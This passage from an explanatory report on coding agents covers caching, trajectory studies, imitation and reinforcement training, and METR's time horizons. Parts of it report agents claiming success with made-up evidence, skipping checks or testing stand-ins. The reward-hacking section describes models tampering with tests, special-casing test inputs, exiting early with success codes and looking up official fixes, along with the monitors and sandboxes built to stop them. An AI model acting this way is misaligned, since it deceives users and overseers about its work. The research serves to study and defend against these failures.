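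A harness can preserve more of the cache by changing old text less often. If it masks many old observations at once, as a staged policy can, it breaks the cache once and then adds new text at the end as usual. Compaction similarly makes one expensive request followed by many cheaper ones. The summary request can also use the cache if the harness adds it to the end of the existing history. Lindenbauer and colleagues sent the old steps to a summarizing model under a separate prompt, so the server had to process almost all of that text at full price.

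### Very large windows

The full history of most single bug fixes fits in a window of 128,000 tokens or more, so shortening it largely loses the main benefit found in the experiments by Fan and colleagues and by Lewis, which was preventing overflow. The remaining benefit is mostly lower cost, and caching has made long histories much cheaper to resend. For a task of 50 steps, a harness with a large window and a good cache may do best to leave the history unshortened.

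Long histories could still harm a model by distracting it, and Lindenbauer and colleagues cite research in which models made poor use of information in long texts. Their Gemini runs provide some evidence on this because the model had a window of a million tokens. Shortening the history raised the resolve rate by about 3 points without reasoning, which could be chance, and lowered it by 4 to 9 points with reasoning. Removing old text is therefore not a safe default, even when the history fits easily in the window. None of these experiments tested a leading model of late 2026 on histories that nearly filled a million tokens.

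Longer projects will still fill such a window. At 2,300 tokens per step, a million tokens last for about 430 steps. Deng and colleagues gave agents a series of dependent changes to the same project, and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code took an average of about 1,900 steps per project. Compaction kept the context within its limit, but the agent had to rebuild some of the context it had lost. In one run that the researchers examined closely, reading and searching increased greatly right after each major compaction.

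## What recorded runs show

Trajectories show details that the resolve rate does not, such as the burst of reading that Deng and colleagues found after each compaction, or whether an agent read an error message before its next edit. Several groups have therefore collected thousands of trajectories and compared successful runs with failed ones.

### Turning a trajectory into data

Raw trajectories are hard to compare because each harness has its own tools and format. For example, one agent reads a file with a dedicated tool, while another prints it with a shell command. Researchers therefore replace each tool call with a label from a short list. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) uses eight labels for kinds of action. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) uses 13, some of which also record how the action turned out. The table shows the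 seven-step catalogue repair labelled both ways.

| Step | What happened | Action only | Action and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read `products.py` | Explore | Read a whole file |
| 2 | Changed the formula | Generate fix | Clean edit |
| 3 | Ran the tests, and one failed | Run tests | Failed test |
| 4 | Searched for `get_page` | Search | Search |
| 5 | Changed `reports.py` | Generate fix | Clean edit |
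| 6 | Ran the tests, and all passed | Run tests | Passed test |
| 7 | Reported to the user | Explain | Finish |

The labels in the last column show that the agent read one file before its first edit, that it searched and edited again after the failed test, and that a test passed after its last edit. They can't show whether the model would have searched without the failed test.

Bouzenia and Pradel labelled their runs largely by hand, which limited them to 120 trajectories. Larger studies label runs with fixed rules. For *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) wrote a program that sorts tool calls by the text of the command and its output, and ran it on 143,209 trajectories. To check it, they had six language models label 500 tool calls. Where at least five of the models agreed, the program chose the same main operation 82.4% of the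 time. It was less reliable at identifying whether a command created, edited or deleted a file (68.8%).

### Longer runs and harder tasks

Early studies found that failed runs are longer and more repetitive than successful ones. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared three agents on SWE-bench and found that failed runs were longer for all three, by between 12.6% (SWE-agent on the Lite tasks) and 82.5% (OpenHands on Verified). Bouzenia and Pradel counted an average of 40 steps in the failed runs of RepairAgent, a bug-fixing agent, and 22 in its successful ones. This is partly because RepairAgent keeps trying until it finds a fix or reaches its limit of 40. RepairAgent also repeated its previous action more often in failed runs (11.3% of the time, against 5.3% in successful ones). The other two agents in the study showed the same tendency, but the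 rates are rough because each agent had only about ten successful runs.

Both studies compared harnesses that ran different models. Majgaonkar and colleagues suggest that SWE-agent's failures were less drastic because it works in many small steps. But SWE-agent ran Claude 4 Sonnet, while OpenHands ran an older Sonnet and the third agent, Prometheus, ran GPT-4o or Devstral. The models could explain the difference just as well.

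Task difficulty is a bigger problem, because a hard task tends to produce both a long run and a failure. Mehtiyev and Assunção could account for difficulty because they had 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents that had all attempted SWE-bench Verified. Each agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when they compared runs of the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6.

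An invented example shows how both results can be true. Two agents attempt an easy task and a hard one ten times each:

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | 22 steps, solves 9 of 10 | 66 steps, solves 5 of 10 |
| Hasty agent | 20 steps, solves 8 of 10 | 60 steps, solves 2 of 10 |

The careful agent averages 59 steps in failed runs and 38 in successful ones, while the hasty agent averages 52 and 28. Yet with both agents' runs combined, the successful runs on each task are slightly longer than the failed ones, because more of them come from the careful agent, which takes more steps. In this example, each agent takes the same number of steps on a given task whether it succeeds or fails, so we could learn nothing about a run's chances by cutting it short or drawing it out.

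The early finding about length therefore holds for any given agent, but it isn't evidence that long runs cause failure. The reversed result doesn't show that longer runs help either, because comparing different agents on one task controls for difficulty but not for differences between the agents. A stronger model may both check its work more and solve more tasks.

Repetition is also an unreliable warning sign, because agents repeat themselves more on harder tasks. Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *What Resolve Rate Hides*, examined 2,500 runs by Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode for search loops, which they defined as ten or more reads and searches in a row without an edit or a test. They found one in 56.1% of failed runs and 41.1% of resolved ones, so a harness that stopped every run with a search loop would also stop about two-fifths of the successful ones. The share of runs with a search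 loop rose from 34.2% on the easiest tasks to 67.6% on the hardest, and rereading the same file followed a similar pattern. Newer agents still repeat themselves more in failed runs, but some of that difference comes from task difficulty.

### How the model, the harness and the effort setting change a run

Badertdinov and Golubev studied 125 combinations of model, harness and settings on SWE-rebench, a benchmark built from recent activity on GitHub. They compared 60 pairs of agents that used the same harness with different models and had solve rates within one percentage point of each other. The comparison used six measures, including the number of tool calls, the share spent on reading and searching, and the number of test runs. In 58 of the 60 pairs, the agents clearly differed on at least three measures. When the researchers split one agent's runs into random halves, the halves differed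 that much only 0.8% of the time.

Models can use very different numbers of tool calls and test runs to solve the same task. On one task, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both succeeded in all five attempts with the same harness. Opus averaged 62.4 tool calls and 12.4 test runs, while Sol averaged 15.0 tool calls and 3.4 test runs.

The harness mostly changed how a model carried out its work. Claude Opus 4.7 made 37.0% of its edits with the built-in editing tool in a general-purpose harness built around the shell, compared with 92.4% in Claude Code.

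The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons, changed the amount of work. These are averages per run for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code on 110 tasks:

| | Low | Medium | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 31.3 | 35.5 | 54.4 |
| Reading and exploring | 14.4 | 17.8 | 27.1 |
| Test runs | 4.7 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Tool calls after the last edit or passed test | 6.1 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Runs that inspected the changes after the last edit | 12.7% | 24.1% | 66.8% |

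At higher effort, the model read far more and usually reviewed its own changes before finishing, but it ran barely any more tests. The researchers set the effort level themselves and kept the model, harness and tasks the same, so the setting caused the change in behaviour. These counts don't show whether the extra reading helped the model solve more tasks.

Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that the model matters more than the harness for success, and that the harness matters less with each generation of models. Changing the model within SWE-agent moved the score by 51.5 points, much more than any change of harness did. The trend across generations is less clear. OpenHands scored 19.4 points more than SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.8 points more with Claude 4 Sonnet, but a third harness scored 10.2 points more than SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet. With Claude Opus 4.5 the gap was 0.9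 points, but between a different pair of harnesses.

### Habits of the agents that solve more

All 19 agents in this study attempted the same tasks, so task difficulty can't explain why some solved more than others. Agents with higher resolve rates tended to make their first edit later (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match), use fewer of their first ten steps for editing (−0.78), and use more of their steps for testing (0.50).

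In two SWE-agent runs on the same Django issue, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4 worked differently. Claude looked through the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit and checked it several times before submitting a correct fix, taking 37 actions in all. GPT-4 found the right file but spent much of its 36 actions editing it over and over. It produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

Claude 4 Sonnet is also a much better model than GPT-4, and differences in model quality could explain all three correlations. Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately and solved 15.1% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.5 in OpenHands typically waited until about the ninth step and solved 78.3%. Making the older model wait that long would probably not help it much. The agents also kept nearly the same habits whether the fix was small or large, so the habits seem to depend more on the agent than on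 the task.

Testing is the weakest of the three predictors. One exception is the agent Trae, which solved 78.5% of the tasks with the model Doubao-Seed-Code while spending only 0.1% of its steps on tests. This fits the experiments in which strong models performed almost as well when researchers withheld test results.

### Where failed runs go wrong

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) traced failed runs from the first mistake to the end. They collected 3,843 completed runs on Terminal-Bench by seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three harnesses (mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands and Terminus 2). They kept only the 89 tasks that had runs from all 21 combinations of model and harness, which left 1,794 runs, of which 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed.

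Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run. Two people then read every failed run and decided the final labels. They agreed closely, although starting from a draft may have made agreement more likely. They marked the decisive error (the mistake that led to the failure), lock-in (the point after which the agent never got back on track), and the first visible sign (the earliest output that reveals a problem).

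| Point in a failed run | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Lock-in | about 12 |
| First visible sign | about 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

Within a single run, lock-in usually came sooner after the error than these medians suggest. The median gap was one step, though a fifth of the failed runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. The annotators knew how each run had ended when they marked these points, so "lock-in" means that the agent did not recover, though it may have been able to.

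In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing and didn't change folders, but the model continued as if it had worked. It wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder. The first error appeared at step 23, when the model tried to record its work and couldn't because it wasn't in a repository. The loop had been running normally, but no earlier result exposed the mistake. A command to print the current folder would have exposed it at step 3.

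The annotators also classified the causes of the decisive errors:

| Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Acting on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% |
| Missing knowledge of a subject or tool | 24.0% |
| Neglecting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| A sound plan, badly carried out | 8.8% |
| An obstacle in the environment | 8.8% |
| Misreading output | 4.4% |
| Ignoring contrary evidence | 4.1% |
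| Acting before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Other | 0.6% |

Zhao and colleagues group unchecked assumptions, neglected requirements, misreadings, ignored evidence and hasty actions as misuse of information that the agent had or could have had. This group accounts for 57.9% of failures overall, and for 44% to 80% depending on the combination of model and harness.

Only 8.5% of failures began with output that the model misread or ignored, and far more began with something it never checked. The two can be hard to tell apart, though. In another run, the system returned an error because it could not find `sudo`, a program for running commands as an administrator. Gemini 2.5 Pro took this to mean that it lacked permission, and created a shared folder in the wrong place. The annotators counted this as an unchecked assumption, but it could also be a misread error message.

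### Recovery and the steps after lock-in

Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs, or about 433, had recovered from at least one error. Together with the 1,184 failed runs, that makes roughly 1,617 runs in which something went wrong, and about 27% of those still succeeded. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts.

Successful and failed runs were about equally likely to contain a visible error signal (74% and 72%). Among the runs with a signal, the agent responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs, but did so before lock-in in only 37% of the failed runs. This is the study's most direct evidence on feedback, but the comparison is uneven because a successful run has no lock-in, so the agent has the entire run to respond. A failed run typically locks in around step 12, often before the first signal appears. The other 63%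 of failed runs may therefore include some where the agent responded after lock-in and some where no signal appeared before it.

The older hand-labelled runs show the same pattern. In all three agents that Bouzenia and Pradel studied, results had no influence on the next action more often in failed runs than in successful ones. For RepairAgent, the rates were 6.5% and 0.9%. Misread results were about equally common in failed and successful runs, so ignored results were the better sign of failure.

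After lock-in, most agents kept working. Zhao and colleagues sorted the failed runs by what the agent mainly did in the remaining steps:

| Behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all wasted steps | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped soon | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Tried to repair the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that could not change the result | 28% | 15% | 9 |
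| Claimed success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Repetition contributed to failure in these runs, but repairing the wrong problem wasted more steps. Such repairs are also harder for a harness to detect, since each one is different and looks reasonable.

A second model could not reliably identify the runs that would fail either. Zhao and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening parts of 600 runs and asked whether each had already locked in. When it said a run had locked in, it was right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the locked-in runs when it knew just the name of the task. Giving it the task's requirements raised that to 28.8%. Many failed runs look like competent work until someone compares them with what the user asked for.

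### Success declared on the wrong check

Made-up evidence of success appeared in 26% of the failed runs, including those where it wasn't the main behaviour. It nearly always began at or after lock-in, so it concealed failures that had already happened. The rate may be lower in newer tools. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agents small tasks with a tempting shortcut. In 12 runs, Codex and Gemini CLI twice took the shortcut and reported the job as done, while most of the agents never did. But the tasks were short, and few of the runs could have gone as badly wrong as a locked-in run on Terminal-Bench.

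Agents finish without running a test much more often than they invent a result, and skipping the test is only weakly related to the outcome. Shu and colleagues found no recognised test near the end of 63.2% of resolved runs and 58.2% of failed ones. The final message claimed success without a passed test to support it in 7.6% of resolved runs and 9.5% of failed ones. Their detector seems to miss many tests, though. It registered a passed test in fewer than 5% of runs, which is hard to believe when agents in other public traces ran tests almost nine times per task.

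A bigger problem is that the agent often checks the wrong thing. In 75.3% of the failures examined in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), the agent either left out the check that mattered to the user or tested a stand-in. One agent's new merging routine passed its test while the live service kept using the old one.

Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 SWE-bench issues that needed only a short fix but that none of their 19 agents solved. The best agent found the right file every time. In one issue, saving and reloading a chart doubled its resolution on certain screens. The agent edited four files that control the display, but the official fix changed three lines in the code that saves the chart. The agents' patches for the 12 issues passed the agents' own tests because those tests were based on the same assumption about where the problem was. Some of the 12 issues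 may have faulty official tests, but in the chart issue the agent clearly treated the symptom rather than the cause.

Such mistakes matter more when the agent builds on them. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 280 chains of 20 programming requests. Each request started from the code left by the previous one, and the agent never learned whether its work had passed the hidden tests. The models completed 66% to 84% of the individual requests but only 51% of the chains on average. They usually submitted once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. When models reviewed finished code to judge whether it worked, they were right 53% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, likewise found that failing agents often stopped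 early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations.

Cuadron and Gupta also tested an intervention, unlike the studies that only compare recorded runs. After a failed request, they told the agent that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code. Agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes, depending on the model. When they received this message after every failed request, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%, although the repairs also broke some tests that had been passing. When the message named the failed test, agents fixed between a quarter and a half of their mistakes. Both messages came with one extra attempt, so the further improvement suggests that knowing which test had failed helped.

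## Training models inside the loop

How well a model can use a message about a failed test depends partly on its training. The first models used in a loop had been trained to continue text and answer in a chat, with little practice at acting, reading the result and acting again. Developers now train coding models on complete runs of the loop.

Auto-GPT, an open-source program from March 2023, gave GPT-4 a goal and called it repeatedly, letting it search the web, save files and run code. Its loop had the same basic parts as a current harness. It became famous within weeks, but users complained that it repeated itself and seldom finished long tasks. OpenAI did not offer models trained to write tool calls until June 2023, so Auto-GPT had to describe the format for these calls in its prompt and rely on the model to follow it.

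Those complaints are anecdotes, but *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) measured something similar. GPT-4o solved 25.3% of a set of programming-contest problems when it wrote three independent programs for each, and 24.3% when it wrote up to three in a row and saw the test results in between.

### Imitation

In imitation, which developers call supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from recorded trajectories. A teacher, usually a stronger model, works through many tasks in a harness that saves each run. The developers discard the runs they consider bad. The student model then reads each remaining trajectory and, at each position, predicts the next token. Training adjusts the student's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the recorded token becomes more likely. The quantity that training reduces is the loss:

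loss = − Σ *m*ₜ · log π(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and π is the probability that the student gives it. The mask *m*ₜ is 1 for tokens that the teacher wrote and 0 for everything else. In the catalogue repair, the student would learn to write the call that reads `products.py` and then, with the file in its context, to write the edit. The file's text affects how the student predicts the edit but adds nothing to the loss. In real use the harness will supply the observations, and a student that had learned to write them might invent a test result instead of waiting for one. In the SWE-agent runs where observations made up 84% of an average step, the loss would cover only the other 16%.

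The teacher model's reasoning is an important part of the training data. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,200 trajectories, and it resolved 41.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. When they repeated the training with the reasoning deleted and only the tool calls left, the model resolved 23.0%, slightly less than the 24.4% it resolved without any of this training.

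### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts. Developers usually build the tasks from public repositories. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes their form, the same as in SWE-bench: an old version of the code, an issue and hidden tests. The harness starts several copies of a task in separate sandboxes, and the model works on each copy until it finishes or reaches a limit. The hidden tests then run on the final code, and the attempt earns a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't.

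A common method compares a model's attempts at the same task. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433.

| Attempts | Reward | Minus the mean | Divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 successes | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 6 failures | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

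Training makes the tokens that the model wrote in the two successful attempts more likely, with a weight of 1.73, and those in the six failures less likely, with a weight of 0.58. Observations don't count here either. A success has more weight when it is rarer, so if only one attempt in eight had succeeded, its score would have been +2.65.

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. A model that nearly always fails therefore improves very slowly, and developers look for tasks that their model solves only some of the time.

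Some developers don't divide by the standard deviation. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, explains why in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Suppose all eight attempts are correct, but a small length penalty gives four of them a reward of 1.00 and the other four 0.99. After division the scores are +1 and −1, so a trivial difference in length affects training about as strongly as the difference between right and wrong code. Without division the scores are +0.005 and −0.005.

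The model also isn't told which step earned the reward. If a successful catalogue repair included a pointless search, that search receives the same +1.73 as the one that found `reports.py`. The difference between them emerges only over many attempts, because pointless searches also occur in failed ones. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists these late and infrequent rewards among the main difficulties. The training it describes still brought Qwen2.5-72B to about 39% on SWE-bench Verified.

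### Whether the trained model reads the feedback

Gehring and colleagues trained two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on about 12,700 contest problems. For each problem, the model wrote a program and the harness ran it on a few public tests. If any test failed, the harness returned the errors and the model tried again, writing at most three programs. The reward was 1 if the final program passed both the public tests and a larger private set, and −1 if it didn't. Training used a second network's prediction of the reward in place of the group average.

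The table shows the percentage of 165 new problems that each model solved with three programs per problem. For each model's middle row, Gehring and colleagues used the same reinforcement learning but let the model write only one program per problem during training.

| Model | Extra training | Three independent programs | Up to three, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | 11.6 | 10.5 |
| 8B | Single programs | 9.9 | 10.9 |
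| 8B | Full loop | 9.5 | 16.0 |
| 70B | None | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| 70B | Single programs | 27.3 | 32.9 |
| 70B | Full loop | 30.3 | 40.1 |

Before training, using the loop raised the larger model's score by 1.6 points and lowered the smaller model's by 1.1. After training in the loop, using it raised the larger model's score by 9.8 points and the smaller model's by 6.5. Training in the full loop improved the larger model's score in the loop by 12.6 points. Some of that improvement came from more practice at contest problems, since training on single programs raised the same score by 5.4 points.

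The trained models could have earned these scores without reading the errors. The untrained ones often submitted the same program again, so a model that had only learned to write three different programs would also have done better. To test this, Gehring and colleagues replaced the error report with one from a wrong solution to an unrelated problem. The run still ended as soon as a program passed the real public tests, so a model that ignored the report and just tried a different program would have scored as well as before.

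The trained models repaired far fewer programs when given the unrelated errors, and the gap in their success rate widened as they were allowed more attempts. But the chance that at least one of ten runs would succeed fell only slightly. The models had evidently learned both to use errors to make targeted repairs and to vary their programs enough to reach a solution eventually without relevant errors to guide them.

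An unrelated error report gives the model false information, which can do more harm than no report, so this test may overstate how much the true reports helped. Another experiment removed the reports during training and told the 8B model only to try again. The model then solved 10.9% of the problems, compared with 16.0% after normal training. But in this version it always had to write three programs, even when the first was right, so it could also replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

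Gehring and colleagues trained both models to imitate more than 300,000 successful trajectories from the untrained 70B model. Neither improved on the new problems, probably because that model made little use of feedback itself.

Loop training also helped less when the model had more attempts. With 100 programs per problem and ten submissions, the 70B model solved 50.3% of problems before training and 54.5% after. The training used 2,304 Nvidia H100 chips for about 20 hours, or about 46,000 chip-hours.

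RLEF helps to explain why early experiments, such as Olausson and colleagues' with GPT-4, found so little benefit from error messages. Trained models may gain less on other kinds of task. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, test results barely raised the scores of much newer commercial agents on familiar repositories. Contest problems have strict time limits and awkward special cases, so a failed test is more likely to reveal something the model had missed.

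### Training data without tests

Setting up working tests for thousands of projects takes a lot of work, and many projects have few tests. Shen and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, generated trajectories without tests. They first gave a teacher model a vague instruction, such as that there was a bug related to a randomly chosen function. The model changed the code and then described the change. In a second run, they gave the model only the description, and it tried to reproduce the change.

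The researchers compared the two patches line by line instead of running tests. If the first patch has ten lines and the second contains six of them, the overlap *r* is 0.6. They called a trajectory hard-verified if *r* was 1, soft-verified if it was between 0 and 1, and unverified if it was 0.

Training Qwen 3-32B to imitate about 25,000 such trajectories, with no minimum overlap, raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 24.4% to 49.5%. The teacher, GLM-4.6, scored 60.8%. In smaller experiments with up to 7,400 trajectories and a different teacher, the required overlap made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.066). There were three training runs at each level, so a difference of two or three points could have gone undetected.

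The result is easy to overstate because Shen and colleagues left out only the final check on the patch. The teacher could run shell commands throughout, so the trajectories still contain real program output that the students could learn to respond to. Even *r* = 1 means agreement with an untested first patch, so the experiment compared degrees of agreement rather than tested and untested code.

A comparison with an earlier data set, SWE-smith, is more direct evidence on whether tests are needed, because its trajectories came from tasks with working test suites. With the same teacher and 4,776 trajectories from each data set, the same student model scored 30.0% when trained on SERA's hard-verified data and 25.3% when trained on SWE-smith's. This shows that useful training data can be made without tests. It doesn't show that tests are harmful, because the tasks also differed and SWE-smith did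 better with an older Qwen model. Shen and colleagues suspect that students first learn general skills, such as finding their way around a project and turning a request into an edit, which even a failed run can demonstrate. Students that have mastered these skills may need examples with correct code, but the researchers could not test this at their scale.

Imitation also took less compute than reinforcement learning. Generating the data and training a model to match DeepSWE took 960 H100-hours, compared with 9,180 for DeepSWE itself, which used reinforcement learning on the same base model. The 960 hours don't include training the teacher. The developer of the strongest model has no better teacher to imitate, which is one reason reinforcement learning remains important at the frontier.

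SERA's student models learned to use SWE-agent's tools, and their performance dropped sharply when another harness used different tool names or even slightly different formatting. In Claude Code, a model would try to call a `submit` tool that didn't exist, or keep checking an edit it had already made correctly. The researchers had to write a program to translate between the two harnesses' formats.

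### Reports from two developers

Cursor avoids this mismatch by training in the same harness that its users run. Its Composer 2 began as Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters, which Cursor trained further on code and then with reinforcement learning. Cognition, which makes the agent Devin, started from newer Kimi models that had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning. The table combines Cursor's figures with those from *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) and *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026). All scores are percentages.

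| Trained model | Base model | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 |
| SWE-1.7 | Kimi K2.7 Code | FrontierCode 1.1 | 30.1 | 42.3 |
| SWE-1.7 | Kimi K2.7 Code | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.7 | 81.5 |
| SWE-2 | Kimi K3 | FrontierCode 1.1 | 44.2 | 50.0 |
| SWE-2 | Kimi K3 | Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5 | 27.3 |

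CursorBench and FrontierCode are the companies' own benchmarks, and Composer 2's gains include the effect of the extra training on code. Composer 2 gained much less on SWE-bench Multilingual, scoring 73.7% compared with the 73.0% Kimi's developer had reported for the base model. Cognition's gains are better evidence for reinforcement learning, because its base models had already been trained with a good deal of it.

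Cursor found that a model's average score and its best result over many attempts both rose throughout reinforcement learning. If training had only made the model more consistent at tasks it could already solve now and then, only the average would have risen.

Both companies describe the scale of the computing they used, but neither gives a total. Every attempt needs its own computer with a working copy of the project. Cursor ran these as virtual machines, on clusters that can each manage hundreds of thousands of them and start more than 500 a second. The chips for training and running Composer 2 were in three regions, and Pan and colleagues used clusters on three continents.

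A reward for success alone can also encourage a model to do too much. In *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, Cognition reported that an earlier model had learned to keep working for longer on hard problems, but also to overthink and check itself excessively. For SWE-2 the company used the reward

*R* = *S* − λ*C*

where *S* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *C* is the cost of the attempt, and λ has a separate value for each effort setting. If λ*C* is 0.05 for a short attempt and 0.20 for a long one, a short success earns 0.95 and a long one 0.80. Both still earn far more than any failure. At medium effort, SWE-2 averaged 53 steps on FrontierCode, compared with 127 for SWE-1.7, and scored higher. Its stronger base model probably accounts for part of that.

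### Training across compactions

A run that outgrows the context window needs compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, and a model can learn to write these summaries itself. Cassano and Rush describe in *Training Composer for longer horizons* how Cursor trains its model to do this, with runs that may each contain several summaries. The final reward applies to every token the model wrote, including the summaries. If a summary omits a failed test and the run then fails, training makes such a summary less likely.

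On difficult tasks in CursorBench, compaction caused half as many errors with the trained summaries as with a carefully written summarizing prompt. The trained summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens, compared with more than 5,000 for the prompted ones. In one 170-step run, an early version of Composer adapted the video game Doom to an unusual simulated processor, condensing more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000 along the way.

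Imitation ties summaries less closely to what happens next than reinforcement learning does. In one *AutoCompact* (2026) example, a model trained only by imitation recorded an unresolved syntax error in its summary and then proposed to finish. After reinforcement learning, its summary for the same task proposed checking the work first. In *CompactionRL* (2026), a language model gave the summaries an average rating of 3.52 out of 5 after training with compaction, a modest improvement over 3.30 after training without it. *SuffiCE* (2026) describes methods of this kind as immature because they are hard to get started and generalize poorly.

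### Passing the tests without doing the task

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns the reward, and hidden tests only approximate what the user wants. A model can pass them by tampering with the test files, by writing code that recognizes the test inputs, or by making the program exit early with a code that signals success. Researchers call this reward hacking. When a task comes from a public repository, the model can also look up the real fix. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a training run at the company Poolside whose score on SWE-bench Pro jumped over a weekend. The model had found the official fixes in the project history, which the task images should not have included. After the team removed that history, agents looked for the fixes on GitHub and elsewhere on the web.

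The Qwen team at Alibaba reported in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that its model solved 60.0% of its training tasks on average, but 72.3% in attempts where it retrieved a ready-made solution and 41.5% in attempts where it tampered with the test program. These are correlations, and the model may have resorted to tampering on harder tasks. But they suggest that the reward would favour looking up the answer, even though the model did so in only 4.3% of attempts at that point.

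To counter this, the team used an agent to check before training that each task's instructions were clear and its tests matched them, and a monitor to look for forbidden shortcuts in the trajectories. On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks that the model resolved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it resolved legitimately rose by half, from 40.22% to 60.53%. If the two shares add up to the usual resolve rate, that rate fell from about 69% to 61%, and a leaderboard based on it would have ranked the better model lower.

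The same shortcuts can inflate the scores of finished models. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved 63% of its successful fixes on SWE-bench Pro rather than working them out. Its score dropped sharply once Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access.

A sandbox can close many of these routes. *LEGO-RL* (2026) hides the project history while the agent works, restores it only for the final check, and controls network access from a separate program that the agent can't change. Cognition used earlier versions of SWE-2 to find weaknesses in its checks and repeatedly tightened them. Tests can also be written so that incorrect code is less likely to pass, whether by accident or by design. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) shows agents tests of individual features but holds back tests that combine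 them, so code written only to pass the visible tests is likely to fail the hidden ones.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that teaching models rules or values did not prevent them from later learning to hack coding tasks. The researchers gave versions of the open model gpt-oss-20b this training, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks that they knew could be hacked. They then tested the models on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating.

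## Deployed use and incident reports

In training and on benchmarks, hidden tests determine whether an agent has succeeded, but people who use coding agents at work seldom have such tests. They choose which tasks to hand over, step in when a run goes wrong, and judge the result themselves. Most evidence about this use comes from the companies that build the agents, which hold the logs and decide which figures to publish. The evidence covers longer and messier work than most benchmarks do, but outsiders can seldom check how typical it is.

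### Task length and running time

In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, introduced the time horizon, a common measure of how much work an agent can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task six times, in a harness METR chose for that model. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

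A two-hour time horizon doesn't mean that the agent runs for two hours, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR attributes much of this to agents taking fewer actions, and so going round the loop less often, because they look up less and can often write code in one go where a person would write it piece by piece. Longer tasks are harder to do in so few steps. METR's example of a typical task of several hours is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem that the agent couldn't have planned for.

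The 50% figure also hides a lot of variation between tasks. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would help only with the last group.

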